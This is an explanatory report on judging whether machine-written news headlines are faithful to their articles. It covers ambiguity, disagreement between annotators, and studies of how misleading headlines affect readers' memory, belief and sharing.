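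Combining measures helps less when they make the same mistakes. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, GPT-6 Astra and Jev were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as expected if their errors were unrelated. If a generator is trained on the scores of several measures and they all wrongly pass "What the council plans for your library", the training makes it more likely to write that headline. The scores would also rise, so a developer needs people, or at least a measure not used in the training, to check whether the headlines have improved.

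## When human judges disagree about sensational wording

Developers test automatic measures against human labels and rely on people to catch what the measures miss. But people disagree about whether an article supports its headline, especially when the headline is sensational. Sometimes one of them has misread the article. Other times they agree on what the article says but interpret the headline differently, and reading more carefully would not help them agree.

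### Headlines with more than one reading

For example, suppose the invented library article also quotes a councillor who calls the plan a mistake, and mentions that the mayor received a pay rise last year. It would then support one reading of each headline below but not the other.

| Source of doubt | Headline | Supported reading | Unsupported reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague verb | Councillor slams library plan | She criticised the plan | She attacked it furiously |
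| Vague verb | Council set to close two libraries | The closures are ready for a vote | The council has all but decided |
| Missing quantity | Libraries could close after March vote | Some libraries could close | All of them could close |
| Question | Will your library survive the vote? | Some branches may close | Every branch is at risk |
| Unresolved reference | The town service facing cuts in March | The libraries | The buses, for example |
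| Figurative word | Axe hangs over two libraries | Closure is possible | Closure is imminent |
| Unstated implication | Libraries face vote after mayor's pay rise | The vote comes later than the pay rise | The pay rise led to the vote |

Context settles some of these doubts. Mordecki and colleagues compare two headlines that mention a scandal without explaining it. Readers already knew which scandal was meant when Andrew Cuomo resigned as governor of New York "amid the sexual harassment scandal", but they had to open the article to find out what "a Donald Trump family scandal" was that overshadowed the start of a Republican convention.

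"Libraries could close after March vote" is ambiguous because it could refer to some libraries or all of them. Adding "two" would make this clear. "Slams" has one meaning here, but it is vague because no sharp boundary separates slamming a plan from criticising it. Two judges who agree on exactly what the councillor said may therefore still disagree about the verb. "Set to" is both ambiguous and vague, because it can mean "ready to" or "likely to", and the second meaning doesn't specify how likely.

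The headline "Libraries face vote after mayor's pay rise" has a misleading implication. Its literal claim is clear and true, but many readers would infer that one event caused the other. That causal claim is not part of the literal meaning, because the writer could add "though the two are unrelated" without contradicting the headline.

Some researchers use "ambiguity" for all of this. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) include implications under the term. One of their examples is the political claim "When President Obama was elected, the market crashed", which PolitiFact's fact-checkers rated "barely true" because it implies that his election caused the crash.

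### The blood test and the "scam"

HonestBait's headline "A drop of blood can detect cancer? Experts clarified: it's a scam!" is a harder case, because the system's developers judged it faithful. The article is about Elizabeth Holmes, who became famous for a technique that was supposed to test for cancer with a single drop of blood, until her lies came out. It also cites an expert who says that liquid biopsies, which look for signs of cancer in blood or other body fluids, are not yet the gold standard and cannot completely replace tissue biopsies.

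Chen and colleagues described this headline as "aligned to the content". They preferred it to two other systems' headlines, which they criticised for containing open questions without answers.

Whether they are right depends mostly on what "it" refers to. If "it" is Holmes's one-drop test, "scam" is a fair word for a product promoted with lies, and the main claim is faithful. The words "a drop of blood" favour this reading. If "it" is the idea of detecting cancer from blood, the headline overstates the article. A test that cannot yet replace another may still be useful, and the expert did not accuse anyone of fraud. Since the headline doesn't mention Holmes, people who have never heard of her have little reason to choose the narrower reading. Some might dismiss a legitimate blood test their doctor offers.

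The words "experts clarified" are a problem on both readings. In the translated excerpt that the paper prints, one expert describes the limits of liquid biopsies, and no expert calls anything a scam. An expert may use the word elsewhere in the article, though, and the Chinese original may have a narrower meaning than the English.

Removing the sensational word would not solve the problem. ProphetNet, one of the systems compared, wrote "Clarification: Blood test cannot determine cancer", which is sober in tone but makes the broad claim that the article doesn't support. "Holmes's one-drop cancer test was a scam" keeps the sensational word and makes clear what it describes.

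### Whether every headline has a yes-or-no answer

Cases like this suggest an argument against labelling headlines simply as faithful or unfaithful:

1. To judge faithfulness, a person compares what the headline claims with what the article reports.
2. Sensational wording often leaves open what the headline claims.
3. A single yes-or-no label for such a headline can therefore be undefined.

A judge does not always need to know which claim the writer meant. "Council axes town's libraries" could refer to two libraries or all nine, but it is unfaithful either way because the council has not decided anything. For an article $d$ and the set $R(h)$ of plausible readings of headline $h$, one can write this as

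$$\text{label}(h)=\begin{cases}\text{faithful} & \text{if } d \text{ entails every reading in } R(h)\\ \text{unfaithful} & \text{if } d \text{ entails no reading in } R(h)\\ \text{undefined} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Only headlines with both supported and unsupported readings, such as the one about the blood test, have no defined label. A publisher can still label them by rejecting every headline that has an unsupported reading. This rule is defensible, but it would reject all seven headlines in the table above, which a more lenient publisher would accept. The label then depends on the publisher's rule as well as on the headline and the article.

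The formula also fails for a headline with no factual claim, such as "You need to see this". There are no readings to check, so the first two conditions both hold and the headline counts as both faithful and unfaithful. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, avoid this by putting sentences without factual content, such as "would you like to learn more?", in a separate class.

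People can sometimes agree on how to turn a question into a claim. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rewrite almost 11,000 yes-or-no search queries as statements, so that "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." Two workers rewrote each question, and their versions differed in only 28 cases. But people who type a question into a search engine want the answer, while a headline writer may ask one to suggest something. Aperstein and colleagues accept questions that express real uncertainty but not those that imply a false premise, such as "Will your library survive the vote?" when the reader uses one of the seven safe branches.

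It is less clear that sensational wording often leaves a claim open to more than one reading. Ding and colleagues had annotators label 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries and keep every label that a plausible reading would justify. Fewer than 1% of the sentences ended up with more than one label. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found that 159 of 1,749 statements from fact-checking benchmarks, or 9.1%, were ambiguous. Wording was the main cause of the ambiguity in about 30% of those, or 2.7% of all the statements. Other causes included incomplete documents, missing background knowledge and rounded numbers.

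Both rates come from mostly sober text. Seo and colleagues had already discarded about 42% of their original examples because a language model, shown only the statement, labeled it ambiguous or impossible to verify. One discarded statement, "This is not considered overpopulation", has the same unresolved "this" as many headlines. The rate for sensational headlines could therefore be much higher, but these studies don't measure it.

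One reply to the argument is that people rarely notice more than one reading of a sentence, and researchers can measure which one they settle on. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this with nine crowd workers per example. The workers had to decide whether "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car". Seven read "I'm afraid" as worry and saw no contradiction, while two read it as a way to break bad news. For "John and Anna are married", five answers fitted the reading that each is married to someone, and four fitted the reading that they are married to each other.

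Individual readers evidently settle on a reading, but not always the same one. Agreement on the ambiguous examples was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.12. After the researchers rewrote each sentence to allow only one reading, kappa rose to 0.67. When the different readings were pointed out, an average of 93.7% of workers accepted all the correct readings of a sentence, but workers also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were slightly garbled paraphrases.

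Liu and colleagues chose these sentences because they were ambiguous, and showed them without the picture, date and outlet that help people interpret a headline, so real headlines probably divide readers less. The reply is still only partly right, because it replaces the yes-or-no label with a share of readers. If 30% of people took the blood-test headline to be about all blood tests, that finding would be clear and useful, but someone would still have to decide whether 30% is too many.

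### How far judges agree

The largest set of graded judgements concerns clickbait rather than faithfulness. *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018) describes the Webis Clickbait Corpus, for which five crowd workers rated each of 38,517 Twitter posts by 27 news publishers as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting. The researchers chose a scale because every post with a link tries to attract clicks to some extent, and readers differ about when this becomes excessive.

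The workers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.21. This measure treats "not" versus "slightly" and "not" versus "heavily" as equally serious disagreements, so it overstates how far apart the workers were. When the researchers merged the four grades into two, kappa rose to 0.36. Trained experts had reached 0.35 on an earlier, smaller corpus, so inexperience was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

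Later projects report much higher agreement. Two of them, *YTClickbait21K* (2026) and *BanClickThumb* (2026), cover YouTube videos, the second in Bengali.

| Dataset | How the judges worked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Webis, in two grades | Crowd workers with several definitions and a few examples | 0.36 |
| Anđelić and colleagues | Volunteers who saw the headline without the article | 0.53 |
| *YTClickbait21K* | Three raters | 0.65 |
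| Mordecki and colleagues | Two of the researchers and a communication specialist, with detailed rules | 0.825 |
| *BanClickThumb* | Trained annotators with written guidelines | 0.83–0.93 |

The two projects at the bottom show that annotators can agree even when the guidelines use words like "exaggerated" and "misleading", as *BanClickThumb*'s do. But high agreement can also come from a rule that settles doubtful cases in advance. Mordecki and colleagues found that "NBA game postponed due to a positive COVID-19 case" could count as clickbait or not, depending on the reader's interest in the NBA. They told annotators to label such cases as not clickbait. The rule makes the labels consistent, but a basketball fan who wants to know which player is infected will still find the headline incomplete.

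Discussion has a similar effect. The annotators for *FaithBench*, a collection of difficult summaries, first worked alone, and their agreement was sometimes as low as zero. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences, even though the researchers encouraged them to keep any original answer they were confident in.

*FaithBench* also used two labels between faithful and unfaithful. "Benign" is for unsupported content that is true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept, and "questionable" is for cases where judgments vary from person to person. Agreement between judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.748 for clearly consistent and clearly unwanted content. It fell to 0.679 when benign content counted as consistent. It was 0.58 when "questionable" became a third option, which shows that the judges also disagreed about which cases were borderline.

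Published error rates depend heavily on how researchers count borderline cases. On these difficult summaries, GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 39% when researchers counted only unwanted content, 52% when they added questionable content and 66% when they also added benign content. Under the same three counts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 49%, 62% and 84%, and its rank among ten models fell from fourth to a tie for seventh. Both models are old now, but the choice of what to count affects any current ranking too.

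Ding and colleagues considered the labels "benign" and "questionable" too subjective and replaced them with more strictly defined ones. A sentence is "out-dependent" if it follows from the document only with the help of outside knowledge. For example, if a document mentions a golfer's green jacket, only readers who know that the Masters winner receives one can conclude that he won the tournament. About 9% of the sentences were out-dependent. A sentence is "ambiguous" if its different readings would get different labels.

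Even unanimous judges can overlook a second reading, as one disputed summary may show. The source reported Turkey's claim that a jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changed this to Syrian airspace. The *FaithBench* annotators all marked this as an error, but Ding and colleagues called it ambiguous because "its" could refer to more than one country. The Syrian reading seems strained, since Turkey would normally warn a jet to leave Turkish airspace, so the annotators may have been right. But judges who disagree about which readings are plausible will also disagree about which sentences are ambiguous.

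Judges disagree mostly about whether a text contains enough evidence to support a claim. In the study by Thorne and colleagues, disagreements between "neutral" and either "supported" or "refuted" were about five times as common as disagreements between "supported" and "refuted". Overall kappa was 0.361. Judges of a headline may likewise find it easier to agree that the article doesn't contradict "fury" than that it supports the word.

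Some disagreement comes from confusing factuality with faithfulness, not from the wording. In an experiment in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), faithfulness labels marked 52.9% of the factually correct answers as hallucinations. Removing the extra details from the answers lowered this to 23.2%. Specifying in the guidelines which of the two to judge would prevent this kind of disagreement with almost no extra work.

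Unclear and wrong labels can also change how programs rank. When Seo and colleagues corrected the mistaken labels in their collection and removed the ambiguous statements, a small specialised checker fell from second to fifth place, behind larger models.

### Alternatives to a yes-or-no label

A graded scale suits vague words, because a judge can call "slams" slightly too strong without deciding where criticism ends and slamming begins. Each judgement takes little more effort than a yes-or-no answer. But people use scales differently, and they may give the same middle score for different reasons. Judges might give the blood-test headline three out of five because they find "scam" a little harsh, or because they see one reading that is accurate and another that is badly wrong.

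Researchers who reuse graded data sometimes discard the grades. In *Click It or Leave It*, Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) combined the Webis ratings with collections that had only two labels, so they split the ratings at the midpoint. As a result, a post with a median rating of "slightly clickbaiting" gets the same label as one rated not clickbaiting at all.

Keeping the spread of judgements preserves more information. If three of five judges call a headline faithful, its "soft label" is 0.6. *ViClaim* (2025), a dataset of claims in videos, gives more weight to judges it considers more reliable:

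$$y_{\text{soft}} = \sum_i w_i a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if judge $i$ applies the label and 0 if not, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The researchers traced much of the disagreement to ambiguous material rather than careless judges.

A reliable estimate of how opinions are split requires many judges. If 60% of all possible judges would call a headline faithful, a panel of five would still have a majority for "unfaithful" about 32% of the time. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) tries to reduce the number of judges needed by also asking them how confident they are. In *VeriTrail* (2025), agreement fell to an alpha of 0.38 on claims where at least one judge had reported being uncertain, which supports asking about confidence.

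A soft label shows how much judges disagree but not why. Two judges who reject a headline may have noticed a second reading or skipped a paragraph. Some projects use statistics to identify unreliable judges, as *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) did after collecting up to six votes per example. This removes careless judges, but it could also remove a judge who regularly notices a reading the others miss.

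Disagreement among annotators is also useful for testing programs. In *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT-4 recognised 83% of the headlines that every annotator had called misleading, but only 33% of those that most, but not all, had called misleading. The samples were small and the model is old. Still, a low score on headlines that divide people is weaker evidence of a bad program than a low score on clear cases.

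Listing the possible readings and checking each one against the article works best for ambiguous headlines. For the blood-test headline, a judge would write down "Holmes's test was a scam" and "detecting cancer from blood is a scam", and mark only the first as supported, so an editor knows what to fix. Liu and colleagues found that agreement rose substantially after they rewrote their sentences, which is good evidence for this method.

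Listing possible readings is also slow and requires skill. Liu and colleagues recruited 37 linguistics students to label 2,616 examples, checked their work, and kept 1,503. No list can be complete. In one collection of sentences that the researchers cite, 5% had at least 650,000 possible readings each, counting every way words like "every" and "some" could combine. Someone has to decide which readings are plausible, and the list does not show how many people would choose each one. Listing readings also helps little with "slams", whose possible meanings form a continuous range.

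Language models have not been good at finding the possible readings of ambiguous sentences. In 2023, GPT-4 produced a correct set for 32% of the examples, compared with 90% for the linguists. Newer models, including GPT-5, still missed most of the ambiguous sentences in the data of Ding and colleagues, though there were fewer than about 20 to find. A model's suggestions can also sway the judges. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found that when people and models disagreed about a summary, adjudicators who saw the model's detailed reasons usually sided with the model. Those reasons may have pointed out real errors, but a confident explanation can also make a strained reading look natural.

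None of these methods is well suited to misleading implications, because a judge who has read the article already knows what happened and may not notice what the headline suggests. Researchers can instead ask people who have seen only the headline what they believe, then compare their answers with the article. Li and colleagues used language models in place of these readers when they built their test of misleading news previews. Human judges then agreed closely on the results, with a kappa of at least 0.81, but most of the borderline cases had already been removed because the test kept only previews that two models had classified the same way.

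Surveying real readers is more expensive, and the questions must be worded carefully. Asking "Do you think all blood tests for cancer are a scam?" could suggest the very belief the question is meant to detect. Some people also held that belief before they saw the headline, so the researcher needs a comparison group that sees a neutral headline or none. The answers apply only to the people asked, and doctors would probably understand the blood-test headline differently from the general public.

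A researcher could also combine the methods by showing the blood-test headline to 50 people and asking them to describe in their own words what they learned. Judges who know the article would group the answers by interpretation and check each interpretation against the text. If 20 people concluded that blood tests for cancer don't work, the estimated share of readers drawing that conclusion would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A developer could recruit 50 readers per headline for a sample of a generator's output, but not for every headline.

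## Reader studies: how distorted headlines mislead and spread

People often see a distorted headline without the article, and some of them believe it, remember it or share it. Any later correction may not reach them. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but mostly with headlines that people wrote. Experiments with machine-written headlines have mainly measured first impressions, such as how polarising a headline seems, so claims about how these headlines affect memory, sharing and correction are inferences.

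The findings on memory probably apply to machine-written headlines too, because readers who don't know that a machine wrote a headline should react to it as they would to the same words from a journalist. The findings on sharing may not apply as well, since people can share a Facebook post with a tap but would have to screenshot an alert. The errors also differ, because most of the misleading headlines in these studies exaggerate or stress a minor point, whereas "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" was false.

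### Headlines seen without the article

Most people who see a headline do not open the article. In Upworthy's tests, readers clicked about 1.3% of the time. If 10,000 people see "Council axes town's libraries" and click at that rate, only 130 reach the article that would correct it. Many of the other 9,870 will scroll past without taking in the headline, but those who are misled by it won't see the correction.

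Other estimates measure different things. Wasike cites research in which only 40% of news readers went beyond the headline. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) cites an estimate that 59% of links shared on Twitter received no clicks. That figure counts links, so a link that three people saw counts the same as one that reached a million. None of these estimates covers Apple's alerts or Google's Discover cards.

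### What readers remember after reading the article

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested people who read the article as well as the headline. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes the first experiment, in which 51 Australian undergraduates read invented news stories about burglaries or deaths in natural disasters. Each story reported a slight recent rise and a much larger long-term fall. Half the students saw a headline about the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and the rest saw one about the minor point, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up".

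Students were all given the full story with one of two headlines, both true but one misleading. In a quiz afterwards, those who had seen the misleading headline got 46% of the answers right, compared with 58% for the others.

According to a *New Yorker* article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), the students remembered the details that matched the headline better than those that didn't, but their inferences about burglary remained sound. The mismatch was so obvious that they noticed it and corrected for it. If so, an obvious machine error may do less harm than a subtle one to people who open the article, though it would still mislead those who don't.

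By contrast, misleading headlines had no effect on memory for opinion articles, but they can affect a reader's judgement of the subject, as Wasike notes. Ecker and colleagues conclude that misleading headlines affect reasoning and behavioural intentions as well as memory. They suggest this happens because the headline steers people towards one interpretation of what follows, and people then have difficulty updating their memory to correct their first misconception.

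A second experiment gave 47 students invented crime reports, each with a photograph of one of the people involved. In some reports, the headline and opening paragraph were about someone other than the person pictured. Students rated photographs of victims and others on the side of justice more negatively when the headline and opening paragraph were about the culprit. Google's Discover cards could produce a similar mismatch, because the headline draws on several articles while the picture comes from one.

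These were small experiments with students at one university, so the 12-point difference is a rough estimate. The memory effect also did not recur in a later test, in which 138 college students read articles about solitary confinement, stem cell research and wildfires. In that test, misleading headlines affected inferences only for the stem cell article.

### Exaggerated headlines and questions

*Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* reports two larger experiments comparing people who read the whole article with people who saw only the headline. The first used a *Cosmopolitan* headline, "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer". The research behind it had found a modest increase in skin cancer among people who drank more white wine than other types of alcohol. Each of the 629 US adults in the experiment saw this headline, a version phrased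 as a question, or an accurate version.

The second experiment had 1,674 participants and used three news stories, each with three possible headlines. For a story about pollution, the accurate headline was "London air pollution cancels positive health effects of exercise in those over 60". The exaggerated headline was "Pollution wipes out benefits of exercise, study suggests", and the question headline was "Does air pollution negate the health benefits of a long walk?" For all three stories, the news outlet had published the exaggerated headline.

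Participants answered three true-or-false questions about the article's content (recognition) and three that required them to apply it (comprehension). The table shows the average number of correct answers out of three in the second experiment. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* states the headline-only averages for the exaggerated and question headlines. The other averages are calculated from the differences it reports.

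| Headline | Recognition, headline only | Recognition, full article | Comprehension, headline only | Comprehension, full article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.68 | 2.06 | 1.63 | 1.83 |
| Exaggerated | 1.13 | 1.87 | 1.02 | 1.66 |
| Question | 1.10 | 1.80 | 1.04 | 1.70 |

Reading the article undid most of the effect of a clickbait headline, but not all of it. People who saw only the exaggerated headline scored 0.55 points lower on recognition than people who saw only the accurate one. The gap shrank to 0.19 points among people who read the article, or about one extra wrong answer for every five readers. This remaining gap supports the paper's conclusion that reading the correct information in an article is probably not enough to fully undo the headline's effect.

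The first experiment was less encouraging. With the exaggerated wine headline, people who read the whole article recognised no more of its content than people who saw only the headline. With the accurate headline, reading the article added 0.73 points. The second experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and covered three subjects, but the first shows that how well an article corrects its headline can vary a lot.

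A low score in the second experiment could reflect ignorance rather than false belief, and only false belief is misinformation. Participants could answer "I do not know", which counted as wrong. Someone who had seen only the question about pollution had learned almost nothing from it and could reasonably choose that answer.

Neither experiment found that the headlines changed how much at risk people felt. In the wine experiment, participants rated their agreement that their own white wine drinking put them at risk of skin cancer. The average was 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, probably because most of them drank little white wine and had no reason to worry whatever the headline said.

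### How belief in sensational headlines changes over time

Sensational wording can make people believe a headline less, at least at first. *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (2025) tested openings such as "Shocking!" and "Warning!" in five experiments with Chinese participants. In the first, 503 people rated how much they believed headlines such as "Shocking! Smoking may bring lower back pain" or the same headlines without the first word. They believed the sensational versions less.

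In *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, Petrova (2025) reports that participants rated the headlines again 54 days later, with openings such as "Shocking!" removed. Belief in the headlines that had originally carried those openings had risen. Belief also rose after two weeks in a second experiment, and in a third among people who had also read a short article.

The researchers explain this by the sleeper effect, in which people first reject a message because it comes with a sign that it is untrustworthy, but later remember the message without the sign. In one of their experiments, however, some participants saw the original headline again, including the sensational word, before giving their second rating. Their belief still rose, so forgetting the word "Shocking!" can't be the whole cause.

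Petrova describes how lost belief returned, but gives no later ratings for the plain headlines, so it isn't clear whether the sensational versions overtook them. Seeing a claim again can also make it seem truer. *You won't believe it! Truth judgments for clickbait headlines benefit* found this effect for clickbait headlines, though it was smaller than for ordinary statements. For ethical reasons, the researchers who tested "Shocking!" used only true health claims. They expect the same results with false claims, which is plausible but untested.

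If belief does recover, a publisher can't count on readers' scepticism to make sensational headlines harmless. A reader may dismiss "Shocking! Council axes town's libraries" at first, then vaguely remember two weeks later that the libraries are closing.

### Sharing without clicking

In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues analysed more than 35 million links from public Facebook posts between 2017 and 2020. People had shared about 75% of them without clicking. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* puts the number of such shares at about 80 billion over the four years.

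The data came from a large set of records that Meta, Facebook's owner, had released for research. The researchers could therefore use recorded behaviour instead of a survey, in which people might not admit to sharing stories they hadn't read, or might not remember. According to PsyPost's *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content*, the links led to 4,617 leading web domains, including CNN, Fox News and *The New York Times*.

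Clicks are only a rough measure of whether people read a story. Someone who reads an article on a newspaper's own site and then forwards a Facebook post about it may count as sharing without clicking. Some people who do click leave the page after a few seconds.

The 75% also includes links with accurate headlines. It shows that people often share a link without opening the article that could correct a misleading headline, but not that distorted headlines are shared more than faithful ones. Users were more likely to share political content without clicking when it was extreme or matched their own views, and committed partisans did this more than neutral users. An exaggerated headline might therefore spread further if it matched partisans' views, but the study did not compare headlines by accuracy.

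The data come from a single platform and end in 2020. The researchers told Penn State that the pattern probably holds on other social media, but they did not test this. On Google Discover, sharing may matter less than Google's decision to show a headline to millions of people.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

A headline that has only a small effect on each reader can still do a lot of damage if enough people see it. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated this effect for COVID-19 vaccines, comparing false stories that fact-checkers had flagged with unflagged stories that made the vaccine look dangerous.

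The researchers first ran randomised experiments with 18,725 people in total, measuring how headlines from 130 stories about the vaccine changed participants' intention to get vaccinated. Other people rated the same headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. This held whether or not the headline was true, according to *Study*, a report from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP.

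Allen and colleagues then used ratings from ordinary people and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that had circulated on Facebook from January to March 2021. They combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link. In simplified form, the average effect on a Facebook user is

$$\text{impact} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i e_i$$

where $v_i$ is the number of views of link $i$, $e_i$ is the predicted effect of one view on the intention to vaccinate, and $N$ is the number of US users, about 233 million.

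Flagged stories had 8.7 million views, or about 0.04 per user. In the experiments, false claims lowered the intention to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 0.06 points for the average user, close to the 0.05 that the researchers estimated. For unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, they estimated a fall of 2.28 points, 46 times as much, because these stories had far more views, even though each view did less harm.

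The most viewed story, from the *Chicago Tribune*, had a headline that began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that the US public health agency was investigating why. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that it had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. Even if each view of the headline did only a sixth as much harm as a view of a flagged story, its total effect would be at least as large as theirs.

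Nothing in the headline was false, but it implied a cause without stating one, as "Libraries face vote after mayor's pay rise" does. According to the article, the cause of death was uncertain. The headline would still pass an entailment test, because the article supports everything the headline states outright.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. It assumes that headlines affect people scrolling through Facebook as much as survey participants who were asked to read them, though people scrolling may barely notice them. The experiments covered only 130 stories, so software predicted the effects of about 99% of the links. Adding up the views also assumes that a person's tenth alarming headline has as much effect as the first. If people stop reacting after a few, the total for unflagged stories is too high, while the total for flagged ones hardly changes because few people saw even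 one.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* notes that the analysis covered links but left out photo and video posts, so the total effect of vaccine content on Facebook may have been larger.

The researchers also estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the unflagged content. A fall of 2.28 points among 233 million people would be 5.3 million people, so the researchers presumably allowed for those who don't act on their intentions. MIT Sloan calls this analysis exploratory, and Allen describes the 3 million figure as a back-of-the-envelope estimate in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*.

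The 46-fold difference is only roughly a comparison between false stories and accurate but misleading ones, because some of the "unflagged" stories, which fact-checkers had not marked as false, may still have been false. Websites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of all views, compared with 0.3% for flagged stories. The researchers also did not compare each headline with its article, so the 46-fold figure includes faithful headlines on alarming stories and is not an estimate of the harm from distorted headlines alone.

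Even so, the study gives good reason to judge headline errors by more than how false they are. David Rand, a co-author, advises headline writers to ask whether a headline is likely to mislead people, as well as whether it is false. A company that checks machine-written headlines could also use view counts to check the most widely shown ones first.

### Corrections

People often keep using information after learning that it is wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2015) tested this effect with both stated and implied claims. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes one experiment's story about jewellery stolen from a couple's home. One version stated that their son "may have taken" the jewellery box. Another mentioned only that he was paying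 off gambling debts, and a third mentioned him without casting suspicion.

About half the readers of each version saw a correction at the end, which explained that the son had been away on business and could not have committed the crime. After a 20-minute task, readers answered nine questions about the facts of the story and nine that required inferences, such as how the thief had got into a locked drawer. This design can show whether people still reason as if the son were guilty after reading that he wasn't.

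An implied claim is hard to correct because there is no false sentence to retract. The *Chicago Tribune* could have published the doctor's cause of death, but it had never stated that the vaccine was to blame. Readers who had inferred this would have had to connect the new information with their own inference.

The BBC can correct its own headline, but it does not know which phones showed a false Apple summary. Apple suspended the feature for news apps, which prevented new errors but did not let people who had seen the old summaries know that those were false.

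### When clickbait puts readers off

Clickbait doesn't always attract people. In January 2016, researchers for the Engaging News Project's *Clickbait headlines* showed 2,057 US adults a traditional headline, a forward reference or a question. Readers reacted more negatively to the questions, according to *Readers perceive question-based headlines more negatively, study shows*. Reactions to forward references and traditional headlines didn't differ. Joshua Scacco and Ashley Muddiman, who ran the study, later found that question headlines also made people less inclined to look for more information.

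This seems to conflict with HonestBait's preference study, in which most of the headlines people chose contained a forward reference. However, those headlines may also have been livelier in other ways. A headline such as "Is this the end for the town's libraries?" might irritate more people than it attracts, even if an automatic score rates it as attractive.

Negative wording raised clicks in Upworthy's tests, but *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* found that its effect depends on what readers want. In the paper's experiments, people looking for credible information took negative language as a sign that someone was trying to manipulate them, and engaged less even with important subjects. The same wording could make a headline more appealing to people looking for enjoyment. A generator trained on Upworthy's clicks may therefore learn a style that would put off readers of a medical news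 site.

Clicks may also bring a publisher little lasting benefit. Yan and Miller (2026) found that polarising content reliably attracts attention but does not lead to subscriptions, and that it reduces readers' commitment when politics is especially prominent. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions therefore has a stronger commercial reason to avoid such content than a site that depends on advertising.

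Plain language is a safer way to attract readers than exaggeration. *Reading dies in complexity* reports thousands of field experiments at *The Washington Post* and Upworthy, in which people were more likely to click on simple headlines than on complex ones. Journalists showed no such preference, so an editor's own taste may be a poor guide to what readers will click on. But a simpler headline can also be less accurate, as "Council closing libraries" is.

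### Experiments with machine-rewritten news

In a University of Bergen study, people found headlines less polarising after a language model changed their emotional framing, and their interest did not fall (Trattner, 2026, *Disse nyhetene klikker vi lettest på*, roughly "The news we click on most readily"). The researchers had first analysed headlines from more than 20,000 articles in the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. Headlines on politics, society and war were more often negative or about conflict than those on lifestyle and entertainment.

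Trattner, who heads the research centre where the study took place, wrote this account for a general audience. The study found no change in interest, which is stronger evidence against a large fall than against a small one. The result is still useful evidence that a headline doesn't have to be angry to be read.

A calmer headline isn't always more accurate. If the invented council had really voted to close all nine libraries, "Council reviews library services" would be calmer because it left out the closures. A publisher that uses a model to soften headlines therefore has to check them against the articles, just as it would if the model made them livelier.

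*Can AI Debias the News?* tested rewritten headlines on liberal and conservative readers in the United States. In its first study, language models replaced individual words in headlines, and in its second they changed the framing more substantially. The changes helped with conservative readers and did not alienate liberals. The paper did not test the reverse case, in which liberals judge rewritten headlines from outlets such as Fox News.

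The researchers asked other people to compare the original headlines with the new ones. Of these raters, 24.0% reported an added, removed or changed factual claim after the word replacements, and 38.1% did after the larger changes. These are shares of raters, not of headlines, and some raters may have counted a change of tone as a change of fact. The effects on readers remained when the researchers controlled for these perceived differences. That makes it less likely that readers were reacting to altered facts, but it doesn't show that the headlines were faithful to the articles. The comparison also wouldn't reveal an error that both versions of a headline shared.

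The models in that study overestimated how well their own rewrites would work. This is another reason to be cautious about simulated readers, because a developer who relies on a model's prediction may expect a rewrite to work better than it will with real readers.

Model-written news can also affect people's feelings without making them suspicious. In *Emotional Reframing of Economic News using a Large Language Model*, angry or fearful versions of economic news left people in a worse mood than a neutral version, while hopeful versions had little effect on mood. Trust hardly varied between the versions, so the angrier wording evidently did not make readers doubt the news, unlike the Chinese participants who saw "Shocking!" at the start of a headline. An angry tone throughout a text may be harder to recognize as sensational than a single loud word.

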